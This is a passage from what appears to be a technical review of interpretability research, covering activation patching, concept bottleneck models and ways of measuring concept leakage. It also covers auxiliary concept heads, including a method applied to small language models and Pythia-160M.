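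Patching fits the definition of use best, because a researcher can predict which way the output should move. If the spur component of an x-ray with a bone spur is replaced with the component from an x-ray without one, the arthritis grade should fall. If the replacement comes from another x-ray with a spur, the grade should barely change. Without this second patch, a researcher cannot tell whether the grade fell because the concept changed or because patching disturbed the state.

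*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much that control matters. Quirke studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on clock-time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the patch had carried general features of the prompt rather than addition itself. None of the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full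 test showed a clean transfer.

Quirke, citing Makelov and colleagues, notes that a patch can also act through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, and has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every real input, and the output is equal to it. Patching along v = (0.6, 0.8) from an input at (−1, 0) into one at (1, 0) produces the state (0.28, −0.96). This changes the output from 0 to −0.96, even though the concept has no effect on the output for real inputs. A search for the direction with the largest effect could easily choose such a v, so researchers should check that patched states resemble real ones.

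Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sensibly recommend describing the result of an intervention as evidence that changing the activations at a given location changes the output under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the effect will persist on new kinds of input.

### Bracket depth: readable, with a disputed use

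In a real task, researchers rarely know which concepts a network should use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by using sequences of nested brackets. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each with two layers and one attention head per layer. The basic task had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

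Three variables describe the structure of such a sequence. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over the sequence ([{}]). Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open, which determines the only correct closing bracket. The basic networks closed 98.2% to 100% of brackets correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least ten symbols earlier.

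The probe's depth predictions correlated 0.67 with the true depth in the basic task and explained 71% to 89% of its variation in four harder versions. Erasing the probe's depth direction in those harder versions did not lower accuracy. Distance was less readable, with a correlation of only 0.35. Erasing two of the probe's distance directions did not lower accuracy either, while erasing two random directions lowered it by 19.7 points. Erasing eight directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they were the probe's and 48.5 points when they were random. The probe had evidently found a part of the state that the output layer hardly uses.

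The results for the top of the stack were very different. When a network had to close a bracket, its second-layer attention placed at least 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 96.7 points in the harder versions, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

The network may still use the other variables. Sharma and colleagues took their probe directions from the final layer's hidden states, which are computed after attention. Attention weights come from comparing queries and keys, two sets of vectors that the network computes from earlier hidden states. Removing the probe's directions from those vectors cut the weight on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, so directions that hardly affect the output layer may help determine the attention weights. However, this follow-up had no random-direction control, and removing any 8 to 32 dimensions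 from a 64-dimensional network might disrupt attention.

Patching pointed to the same attention step. Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket so that the network failed, then restored the original activations one stage at a time. The network did not recover at all when they restored the state before second-layer attention, but recovered fully when they restored the state after it. Only the first result is informative. As they note, the full recovery is automatic, because nothing later in the network can bring the changed bracket back.

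They also trained four copies of the same architecture on artificial sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. In three copies, blocking the second-layer link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth it did not, because the first layer had already carried part of the information about the subject to the verb. Blocking the link in both layers made that copy fail too. Testing only the second layer would have missed the fourth copy's reliance on the subject.

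Backup routes like this are a particular worry with scaffolds, because ordinary training may have put a second copy of the concept outside the scaffolded layer. If ablation at that layer has no effect, the researcher should refit a probe at the later layers. If the probe still detects the concept, the researcher should repeat the erasure across layers.

### A neutrino model with two outputs

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between the presence of concepts in a model and the model's use of them. The network, PolarBERT, reads light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and summarises each event in 256 numbers. An output layer, the direction head, predicts where the neutrino came from using only those numbers, so no information can bypass an intervention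 on them to reach the prediction.

During pretraining, the network learned to predict each event's total charge, a measure of brightness, but it was not trained to predict how noisy an event was. The researchers looked for named concepts in its summaries using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each summary as a combination of a few directions from a list of 1,024. One direction was active for bright events with little detector noise. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUC of 0.91, and still reached 0.79 after the researchers matched the two groups on pulse count, total charge and other properties.

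Removing this feature changed the average error of the direction head by 0.034 degrees, while removing unrelated features that were active about as often changed it by 0.024 degrees. To show what a large effect looks like, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues replaced the whole summary with its average, which moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. A backup copy of the information in related features is unlikely to explain the small effect, because removing 194 of them together also did almost nothing. Writing the values from clean events into noisy ones did not change the prediction either. Removing the group had little effect in three of four independently trained autoencoders. In the fourth, the group included a feature that the autoencoder needed to reconstruct the summary at all, and removing the group shifted the output by about 10 degrees.

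Zero ablation alone can wrongly suggest that the head uses a concept, as another direction shows. This direction tended to be more active in brighter events, and setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0 degrees for bright, clean events. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, which was lowest when the direction was left unchanged. The head's accuracy therefore depended on the direction staying near its usual value, and higher values did not act as a signal of greater brightness.

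The researchers then trained a second output layer on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This uncertainty head did use the bright-clean feature. With all four autoencoders, removing the feature had a much larger effect than the matched controls, multiplying the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36. So even if a hospital's arthritis grade doesn't depend on a scaffolded concept, a second output that estimates the grade's reliability might.

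The bracket networks had no scaffold. The closest thing to one in PolarBERT was the charge prediction in its pretraining, which did not cover noise. The two studies therefore mainly show what can happen without a scaffold, although Dingeto found a similar split for content that a scaffold had designated.

### Correcting a concept and measuring the loss

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They tested how a network responds to edited concepts before and after fine-tuning it with a concept head. They split the network into a first part, which produces a hidden state z, and a second part, g, which turns z into the answer.

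The test has three steps. First, they fit a probe q that predicts the concepts from z, using a small labelled set. Next, given desired concept values c', they look for a new state z' that minimises

λ·(concept loss of q(z') against c') + distance(z, z').

The first term pulls z' towards a state in which the probe reads the desired values. The second keeps it near the original, and λ sets the balance. Finally, they pass z' through g and compare the new answer with the old one. Intervenability is the average of

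(loss of the original answer) − (loss of the answer after the edit).

Suppose the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.60, and setting the concepts to their true values raises this to 0.80. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so this x-ray enters the average as 0.29. A positive average means that correcting the concepts tends to improve the network's predictions.

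A score near zero may mean that the network does not use the concepts. As Laguna and colleagues acknowledge, it may also mean that the network represents them so well that there is nothing to correct. This is a serious problem for judging scaffolds, because a successful scaffold should leave few errors in the concepts. When there are few errors, it is better to write in wrong values and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In one example from Laguna and colleagues, editing the attributes of a correctly classified grizzly bear changed the answer to polar bear.

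The main comparison used artificial data with 50,000 examples and 30 known concepts. In the "bottleneck" version, these concepts completely determine the answer. In the "incomplete" version, the answer also depends on 90 hidden concepts. The table gives average results for the bottleneck version over ten runs, without any edits.

| Network | Concept AUC | Answer AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.716 | 0.686 |
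| Fine-tuned with a concept head | 0.784 | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.716 | 0.695 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.837 | 0.713 |

The concept head made the concepts easier to read, raising the AUC from 0.716 to 0.784, but the answers hardly improved. Since the concepts fully determine the answer in these data, one might expect a network that used its better concepts to answer better. But even the bottleneck gained only 0.027, and answer AUC varied by about 0.04 between runs, so this is only a weak hint that the network doesn't use them.

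On the incomplete data, correcting the concepts helped the network with the concept head less than it helped the untouched network, so adding a concept head need not make a network respond better to corrected concepts. The gain in readability comes from the bottleneck data and the smaller benefit from corrections comes from the incomplete data, so these results do not show that the head made concepts both more readable and less used in the same network. Corrections could also have helped less because the concept head had already corrected many of the concepts, leaving less for the true values to add.

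Among the real datasets, correcting the concepts improved even the untouched network for animal photographs with 85 attributes, but not for two collections of chest x-rays. In one of these collections, MIMIC-CXR, a probe could read the 13 clinical findings with an average AUC of 0.743, but setting them to their true values did not help the network classify x-rays as normal or abnormal. Fine-tuning with a concept head raised the concept AUC only to 0.748.

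Intervenability also depends on how the edits are made. Nonlinear probes produced more effective edits than linear ones on the artificial data and the animal photographs. When Laguna and colleagues measured the distance between states by angle, edits to the untouched animal network slightly lowered its AUC. They also found that many edited states lay outside the region that real inputs occupy when λ was 0.4, yet the main experiments used 0.8. Part of the measured effect may therefore reflect how the network handles states it would not normally produce.

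### Training for use

An auxiliary head rewards a network for making concepts readable, but a developer can also directly reward the network for using them. Laguna and colleagues did this by fine-tuning for intervenability. They set a random half of the concepts to their true values, edited the hidden state to match, and trained the second part of the network to give the right answer from the edited state. They kept the first part and the probe fixed.

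Because the hidden states did not change, the concepts remained as readable as before, with an AUC of 0.716. But edits became much more effective. On the bottleneck data they worked about as well as in a concept bottleneck, and on chest x-rays they worked better. Without edits, the network also performed better on MIMIC-CXR, where its AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck. On the bird photographs, though, its accuracy without edits fell visibly below that of the untouched network.

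These tests took place after fine-tuning, so the greater response to concepts was in the weights and did not need the training signal. But they used the same kind of probe and editing rule as the training, so the later layers may have learned to respond to those particular edits. Patching between real x-rays would be an independent check. Laguna and colleagues did not then train the network on the task alone, so their results don't show how long the effect would last under such training.

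*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which makes patching part of training. The developer first writes a rule for how the answer should depend on the concepts and assigns each concept a place in the hidden state. During training, the network processes two inputs, and one concept's activations from the second replace those in the first. The loss compares the resulting answer with the answer the rule gives after the same swap.

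Suppose a knee's grade is 3 times its narrowing, plus 0.5 if it has a spur or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. X-ray A has narrowing of 0.2 and a spur, so its grade is 1.1. X-ray B has no spur. If we replace A's spur activations with B's, the rule gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A network that represents spurs perfectly but grades on narrowing alone would still output 0.6, and training on that error of 0.5 would push it to use the spur. An auxiliary head's loss would not penalize this network, because its concept predictions are already correct.

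Geiger and colleagues compared their method with multi-task training, the method most similar to an auxiliary head, on tasks with images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences. Networks trained with their method followed the intended rules more closely. They also proved that a network with zero interchange loss carries out the rule at the chosen places. The method helps only if the rule is right, so if spurs should not affect the grade, training the network to respond to them makes it worse.

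When this training ends, the swaps stop and there is no component to remove, so the deployed network gives the same answers as it did at the last training step. The proof applies to those weights. If the developer trains further on the task alone, the loss no longer holds each concept in its assigned place. The task loss still partly protects concepts that the answer depends on, because disturbing them tends to raise it, but it doesn't protect readable concepts that the answer doesn't use.

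## Measuring concept leakage

If editing a concept's score changes the answer, the model uses the score. It may still not use the concept, because the score can hold other information that the edit also overwrites. Any such information that the model can exploit is concept leakage. A network could pass a probe test and an intervention test for "bone spur" while basing much of its answer on other information in that score.

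### An accurate score that carries something else

Suppose a concept C and a label Y are independent fair coin flips, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A network gives C the following scores.

| C | Y | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding the score at 0.5 always recovers C, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each combination has its own score, so a later layer that can distinguish the four scores also learns Y. A fair coin holds 1 bit of information. C reveals 0 bits about Y and the score reveals 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit.

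Joint training can reward this. With scores very close to 0 and 1, the concept loss is almost zero, but the network can only guess Y, which gives a task loss of 0.69 under the usual logarithmic loss. With the four scores above, the concept loss averages 0.31 and the task loss can fall to almost zero. If the two losses have equal weight, leaking gives the lower total loss. A concept weight λ above about 2.2 makes the total higher for those four scores, but it doesn't prevent leakage. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 distinguish the two values of Y just as well as 0.9 and 0.6 do, with a concept loss below 0.01.

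Leakage also arises when training doesn't reward it. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) presents almost exactly this example, using points in a plane with one cluster for each combination of C and Y. The concept network learned only C, by drawing a line between the clusters with C = 1 and those with C = 0. Clusters farther from the line got more extreme scores, and distance from the line happened to depend on Y. A classifier that saw only the scores predicted Y with 85.6% accuracy. Rounding the scores first reduced accuracy to 49.5%.

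### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottleneck models on Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, each with only one of the ten clinical variables in its concept layer. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same variable. A model that passes on only the concept should not beat its oracle by much, but the jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles. For one of the variables, the jointly trained model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten, while the oracle's error was 0.80. When the first part of the network learned that variable from the concept labels alone, the error was 0.75, so most of the extra information came from joint training.

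The researchers also mapped which pixels affected each concept score in the bird photographs. The wing pattern score depended on the whole bird, and the leg color score didn't depend on the legs. The researchers caution that the mapping methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks. But a later study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities*, altered irrelevant parts of the input instead and found that many concept predictors rely on those parts.

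Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concepts were useless. As Lockhart and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers removed every three and four from a set of handwritten digits, then had a bottleneck classify the remaining digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a three" and "is a four". (The original paper refers to fours and fives, but the logic is the same.) Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values contain no information. The bottleneck was still right about 69% of the time. Its concept network had trained only on concept labels, so small differences among its "no" scores must have reflected the shapes of the digits. Lockhart and colleagues reran the test and got 67.3% accuracy with the raw scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

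### Whether rounding is enough

Developers could avoid much of this leakage by passing on only rounded scores. They often don't because the most accurate bottlenecks pass on probabilities, as *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains.

Researchers also disagree about whether rounding fully prevents leakage. Lockhart and colleagues write that it does, while Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that leakage may remain whatever form the concepts take. A rounded score that always equals the true concept can't carry any other information, but if the score is sometimes wrong, the pattern of errors can carry information about the label. For example, a network that output "no bone spur" for every severely arthritic knee would leak the grade through its errors.

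Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept is impossible to determine whenever Y = 0. A concept score near 0.5 can correctly reflect that uncertainty and also indicate that Y is probably 0, which the true concept does not reveal. With rounded scores, the classifier was right 51.9% of the time. When the researchers averaged the rounded scores from repeated runs of the concept network with dropout on, accuracy rose to 95.2%. The same method stayed at chance on the four-cluster data. They count the improvement as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but any measure that counts all the information concept scores give about the label beyond the true concept will record it as leakage. A leakage measurement above zero therefore doesn't always mean that the concept scores encode anything more than uncertainty about the concept.

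### Measuring the leaked information

The most direct measures compare predicted concepts with their true values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, first posted in April 2025, introduced two such scores. Write c for a true concept, ĉ for its predicted score and I(a; b) for mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b. Then

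concept-task leakage (CTL) = average of I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y) over concepts,

inter-concept leakage (ICL) = average of I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over pairs of concepts.

In the four-score example, CTL is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. ICL would be positive if, for instance, the scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing were more closely related than spurs and narrowing are in real knees.

These measures treat concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information that several concept scores carry together. Suppose one concept score encodes a random bit r, and another encodes a bit that equals r when Y = 0 and its opposite when Y = 1. If Y is a fair coin, neither bit reveals Y or the other bit, so both measures are zero, but comparing the two bits reveals Y. CTL can also understate leakage when concept predictions are poor, because the information lost through mistakes offsets the information that leaks in.

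Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by using all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. Two classifiers are used to estimate the leakage. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The leakage is the first classifier's average logarithmic loss on test examples minus the second's. In the four-score example, the first classifier can only guess, so its loss is 1 bit, and the second can reach a loss of zero.

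The estimate is accurate only if the two classifiers predict well and give well-calibrated probabilities. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. When they reduced the true leakage, the estimates fell in nearly every setting. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so a small positive estimate from a small dataset is weak evidence of leakage.

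Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by classification performance instead of bits. Their LEAK score builds on the idea behind the digit experiment that irrelevant concepts should be poor predictors. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first ℓ concepts, they fit one linear classifier to the true values and another to the predicted scores, and subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found.) They repeat this for every ℓ, count negative gaps as zero, average the gaps, and rescale the result to a maximum of 1. LEAK needs no probability estimates, but its linear classifiers can't detect every pattern. In the four-score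 example, Y alternates between 0 and 1 as the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it classifies at most three of the four correctly.

### Testing whether the model relies on it

Like probes, all these measures show only what a classifier can find. The model's behavior gives more direct evidence. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) ran two behavioral tests in November to check whether a new kind of bottleneck leaked.

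In one test, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, moving each image's labels as a set, and retrained the models. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then score no better than chance. On a task with 100 classes, a bottleneck that passed on rounded concepts scored 1.0%, which is chance. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts from an image-and-text model called CLIP and passes on unrounded scores, reached 65.3%, about as high as with the real labels. Because this test requires retraining, it shows what a design can do without meaningful concepts. The original model may have relied more on its concepts.

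Park's other test keeps the trained model and sets its concepts to their recorded values, which should raise accuracy if the model relies on the concepts' meanings. On a ten-class task with 143 concepts, setting 50 of them lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, but raised the rounded bottleneck's from 86.8% to 89.3%. CLIP supplied the recorded values, so some were probably wrong, but the rounded bottleneck still benefited from them.

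Replacing a model's concept scores with the true values corrects mistakes and also removes any other information the scores held. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by replacing the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This corrects no mistakes, so any loss of accuracy must come from the replacement itself. The researchers tested four designs on images of fictional robots, using a known rule that links body parts to robot type. For a label-free bottleneck with concepts that CLIP had labeled, the model's own answers lowered accuracy on the edited robots by 11.3 points, and the true values lowered it by 14.7. With concepts that a language model had written, both lowered it by 7.8 points. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage, but some of the loss could instead come from giving the last layer values it rarely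 received in training.

| Measure | What it requires | Result for the four scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL and ICL (Parisini and colleagues) | Scores, concept labels and, for CTL, task labels | CTL is 1 bit | Information spread over several scores |
| Conditional information (Makonnen and colleagues) | The same, plus two calibrated classifiers | 1 bit | Small leaks in small datasets |
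| LEAK (Debole and colleagues) | The same labels and pairs of linear classifiers | Finds only part of it | Patterns that are not linear |
| Shuffled labels (Park) | Complete retraining | Scores alone are not enough | What the original model relied on |
| True concepts (Park) | Concept labels and the trained model | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | Leakage that the benefit of corrections outweighs |
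| Own answers (Skirzyński and colleagues) | The trained model, without concept labels | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | Leakage through wrong answers |

The last two results assume a model that predicts Y perfectly from the score. Once the score is 0 or 1, it contains only C, and the model can predict Y no better than chance.

### A model that scores near zero by ignoring its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also computed CTL and ICL for all four designs. The concept list for this comparison named six foot shapes, but 40% of the test robots had one of four others, so every foot concept was false for those robots. The last column below shows how accuracy changed on the edited robots when the researchers used each model's own answers.

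| Design | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck, which gives each concept a distribution | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck, which learns concepts and labels together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

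The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage by CTL and ICL. But it predicts the label directly from the image, without using its concept scores, unless someone edits a concept. An edit makes it switch to predicting from the concepts, which is why its accuracy fell by six points. So a low leakage score can't show that a model uses its concepts.

The standard bottleneck has the opposite result, with some measured leakage but no loss of accuracy. Either its last layer does not use the extra information, or that information is in wrong yes-or-no answers, which this test leaves in place. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

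Further tests on the concept embedding model show that leaked information can go largely unused. A new probe trained on robots with unlisted feet told pointed from flat feet at least 99% of the time. However, the model classified only 71% to 83% of those robots correctly, compared with 90% to 91% of the others. It had encoded the missing concept in a form that its last layer, trained on the listed shapes, could barely use.

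### Is leakage harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that practical models often need some leakage because most concept lists are incomplete. If a list of animal attributes leaves out scales, a model that receives only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

The paper calls leakage benign when the representation has two separable parts. One part holds the concept, and an intervention changes only that part. The other holds the information needed to predict the label that the concepts don't provide. The four scores don't meet this criterion under the usual kind of intervention. If a person confirms that C is present by changing 0.6 to 1, the edit also erases the information about Y.

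To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss term that penalizes the model for wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. This pushes the last layer to use the corrected concepts and the rest of the network to supply the information those concepts lack.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores as a side channel. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck designed to avoid leakage. Its concept scores were about as accurate, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the bottleneck. Correcting concepts improved the leaky model further, but corrections had little effect on the same design trained without the extra loss term.

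This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and the robot experiments support both points. The concept embedding model trains with random corrections, which has a similar effect to the extra loss. With the incomplete concept list and every concept corrected, it reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the standard bottleneck. But no leaky design beat an ordinary network's 88%. With automatically chosen or labeled concepts, correcting them to their true values made almost every model less accurate.

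Critics also object that people can no longer understand a prediction from the concepts if other information contributes to it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this without first defining interpretability, and compares the models' weights. For each bird species, the leaky model shared on average 4.31 of its five largest weights with the non-leaky model. Two non-leaky models from different random starts shared 4.45, and a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.01. The leaky model's strongest weights are therefore on much the same concepts as the non-leaky model's. However, 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from the concepts. A better test would keep the 22 concept scores of one bird, insert the other 500 activations from a different bird, and count how often the prediction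 changes.

A further objection is that leakage may be unsafe, because the leaked information may be a shortcut that fails on new data, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on x-rays of severe cases. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but treats it as a general problem with neural networks and does not try to rebut it. That is a fair limit on the paper's scope, but it does not reduce the risk for a hospital that uses the model.

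*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the label can be useful if developers control it, but considers information about other concepts always undesirable. If a change that leaves an apple red also changes the model's score for "edible", that score no longer means what its name suggests. Debole and colleagues also leave open whether developers should avoid leakage at all costs.

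The defence is convincing for a model that keeps its concept layer, stores the extra information separately and trains with corrections. It is much weaker when the extra information is hidden inside a concept's own score, because a reader can't see it there and correcting the score destroys it.

### After the concept layer is gone

Removing the concept layer removes the leaky scores, but not the information behind them. Suppose the hidden layer under the four scores holds two numbers, C and Y, and the concept layer computes

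score = 0.1 + 0.5·C + 0.3·Y.

A developer removes this layer and fits a new output layer to predict Y. The new layer can put all its weight on the second number. C is still perfectly decodable in the deployed model, but the model no longer needs it. If the concept layer had computed 0.1 + 0.8·C instead, leakage would have been zero, but the hidden layer and the deployed model would have been the same.

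Leakage measured before removal is therefore useful mainly as a warning. The scores can't contain more information about the label than the hidden layer they come from, so high leakage proves that the layer holds label information beyond the concepts. In Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray models, for example, the layer under a single concept must have held nearly all the label information that the joint model with ten concepts used. Low leakage doesn't show that the layer lacks such information, because the concept layer may have blocked information that the new output layer can reach. For an auxiliary head, the link between leakage and the main output is even weaker, since the head's scores never fed into that output.

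Of the measures above, Makonnen and colleagues' transfers most easily, because their formula allows any hidden state in place of the concept scores. However, a high value no longer indicates a fault, because a deployed model's hidden layer is supposed to contain information about the label. It shows only that the layer contains information about the label that the concepts don't account for, which bears on whether the concepts are sufficient. Hidden layers can also have thousands of activations, so the two classifiers need enough examples to handle that many inputs.

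CTL, ICL and LEAK need a score for each concept. A fresh probe can provide one, but the metrics then measure leakage in the probe's score, which the deployed model never computes. A classifier trained only on the concept can pick up label information by accident, as happened with the four-cluster data. Comparing the model with a twin would show how much of this leakage occurs without the scaffold.

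The own-answers test can be adapted to a hidden layer. A researcher would use a probe to decide whether each x-ray shows a bone spur, then replace the activation along the probe's direction with its average for x-rays that get the same answer. If the grades change, the direction carries information that the model uses beyond the yes-or-no answer. Like any ablation, the test needs random directions as a control. Shuffled labels also work if the developer repeats the whole process, including removing the scaffold. If the model trained on shuffled labels performs equally well, the task can be done without the real concepts, although the original model may still use them.

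Parisini and colleagues report that their leakage scores strongly predict how concept-based models behave, but those models still have their concept layers, as do the models in the bird, digit and robot experiments. These results don't show whether a model with high leakage is more likely to stop using its concepts once the layer is removed. To find out, researchers would have to measure leakage in several bottlenecks, remove the concept layers, fit new output layers and run ablations on the deployed models.

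## Models whose auxiliary heads are cut off

After a developer cuts off an auxiliary head, all that remains of it is its effect on the other weights, and its loss directly trained only some of those. This is why a deployed model can represent a concept very clearly without using it.

### What the head's loss changes

Call the weights of the layers below the head θ, the weights that lead from there to the answer φ, and the head's own weights ψ. Training minimises

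L = L_task(θ, φ) + w·L_head(θ, ψ),

where w sets the weight of the head's loss. Each training step moves every weight against its gradient, the rate at which the total loss rises with that weight. The gradients are

for θ: ∂L_task/∂θ + w·∂L_head/∂θ,

for φ: ∂L_task/∂φ,

for ψ: w·∂L_head/∂ψ.

The auxiliary head's loss doesn't depend on φ, the parameters of the later layers, so it adds nothing to the gradient for φ. The loss can train the lower layers to represent the concept, but not the later layers to use it.

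Suppose two knee x-rays, A and B, have the same joint narrowing, h₁ = 0.2, but only A shows a bone spur. The model's output is a₁·h₁ + a₂·h₂, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 0. h₂ starts at 0 for both x-rays, and the auxiliary head, which has a weight of 1 on h₂, gives each a 0.5 probability of a spur. With the head's loss weighted by w = 0.1, its gradient is 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.05 for A's h₂ and 0.1 × (0.5 − 0) = +0.05 for B's. Training therefore raises h₂ for A and lowers it for B, until a probe can distinguish them. If the correct grade is 0.6 for both, the task error is zero throughout, so a₂ stays at 0.

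Suppose that spurs matter and the correct grades are 1.1 for A and 0.1 for B. The errors are −0.5 and +0.5, and with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a₂ is the error times h₂. While h₂ is 0, the gradient is 0, so the network can't start using the spur. Once the head's loss has moved h₂ to +1 for A and −1 for B, the gradient is −0.5 for both, and the task loss raises a₂. Real networks start from random weights and seldom get stuck so completely, but a head can still lead a network to use a concept indirectly, by getting it to represent the concept so that the task loss then rewards using it.

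The method grew out of deep supervision, a 2015 technique that attaches extra output layers, or heads, to hidden layers. These heads predict the task's own label, which gives the lower layers a stronger training signal. Fuchs and colleagues instead had the head predict a different property. They trained a network only on block towers in which each block's balance, judged separately, is a misleading guide to whether the whole tower stands. Without a head, the network judged 51% of test towers correctly, no better than guessing. With a head that predicted where the instability begins, it reached 90%. The head clearly changed what the network did, but its labels were a finer version of the answer itself, so the concept was as useful for the task as it could be.

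They also reversed the head's effect by making λ (their name for w) negative, which trained the lower layers to make a property harder for the head to predict. The network in this test had trained on towers where single-block balance was a reliable guide, and it did badly on towers where that guide was unreliable. Making single-block balance harder to predict raised accuracy from 66% to 88%. This is fair evidence that the original network had relied on single-block balance, although retraining may have changed other things too.

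### Facts that a language model does not need

Dingeto applied the same kind of loss to language models in July 2026, under the name RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It was meant to let people check statements about a model's hidden state against the state itself.

The first models were small eight-layer transformers, which Dingeto trained from scratch on 120,000 invented stories. Each story introduces a name, a place and an object from a template, followed by a fixed sentence, an activity and an ending. Linear heads read the fourth layer at the fixed sentence. The model has to retain the name to predict it when it appears again later, but next-word prediction creates little pressure to retain the place and object, which don't reappear.

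When models trained with heads, fresh probes read all the designated facts with 100% accuracy in all five runs, three on these stories and two on stories set in a marketplace. The prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. In one pair of models, the share of statements about names, places and objects on which probes were more than 90% confident was 37% for the model trained without heads and 100% for the model trained with them. The heads could not read the activity or the ending, which the model had not yet seen, so they were reading the hidden state rather than exploiting a regularity in the template.

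The place and object are a nearly pure example of what we would expect from the gradients. The auxiliary heads made the model represent these two facts, which hardly matter to the rest of the story, and doing so required almost nothing extra.

### Pythia-160M

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens of ordinary text, with heads on its sixth layer. For each of 8, 64 or 512 common content words, a head predicted whether the word had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another head predicted which of the words, if any, was eight positions back. The table gives the results of fresh probes for the word-presence targets. "Balanced" means the loss gave extra weight to the rare cases where a word was present.

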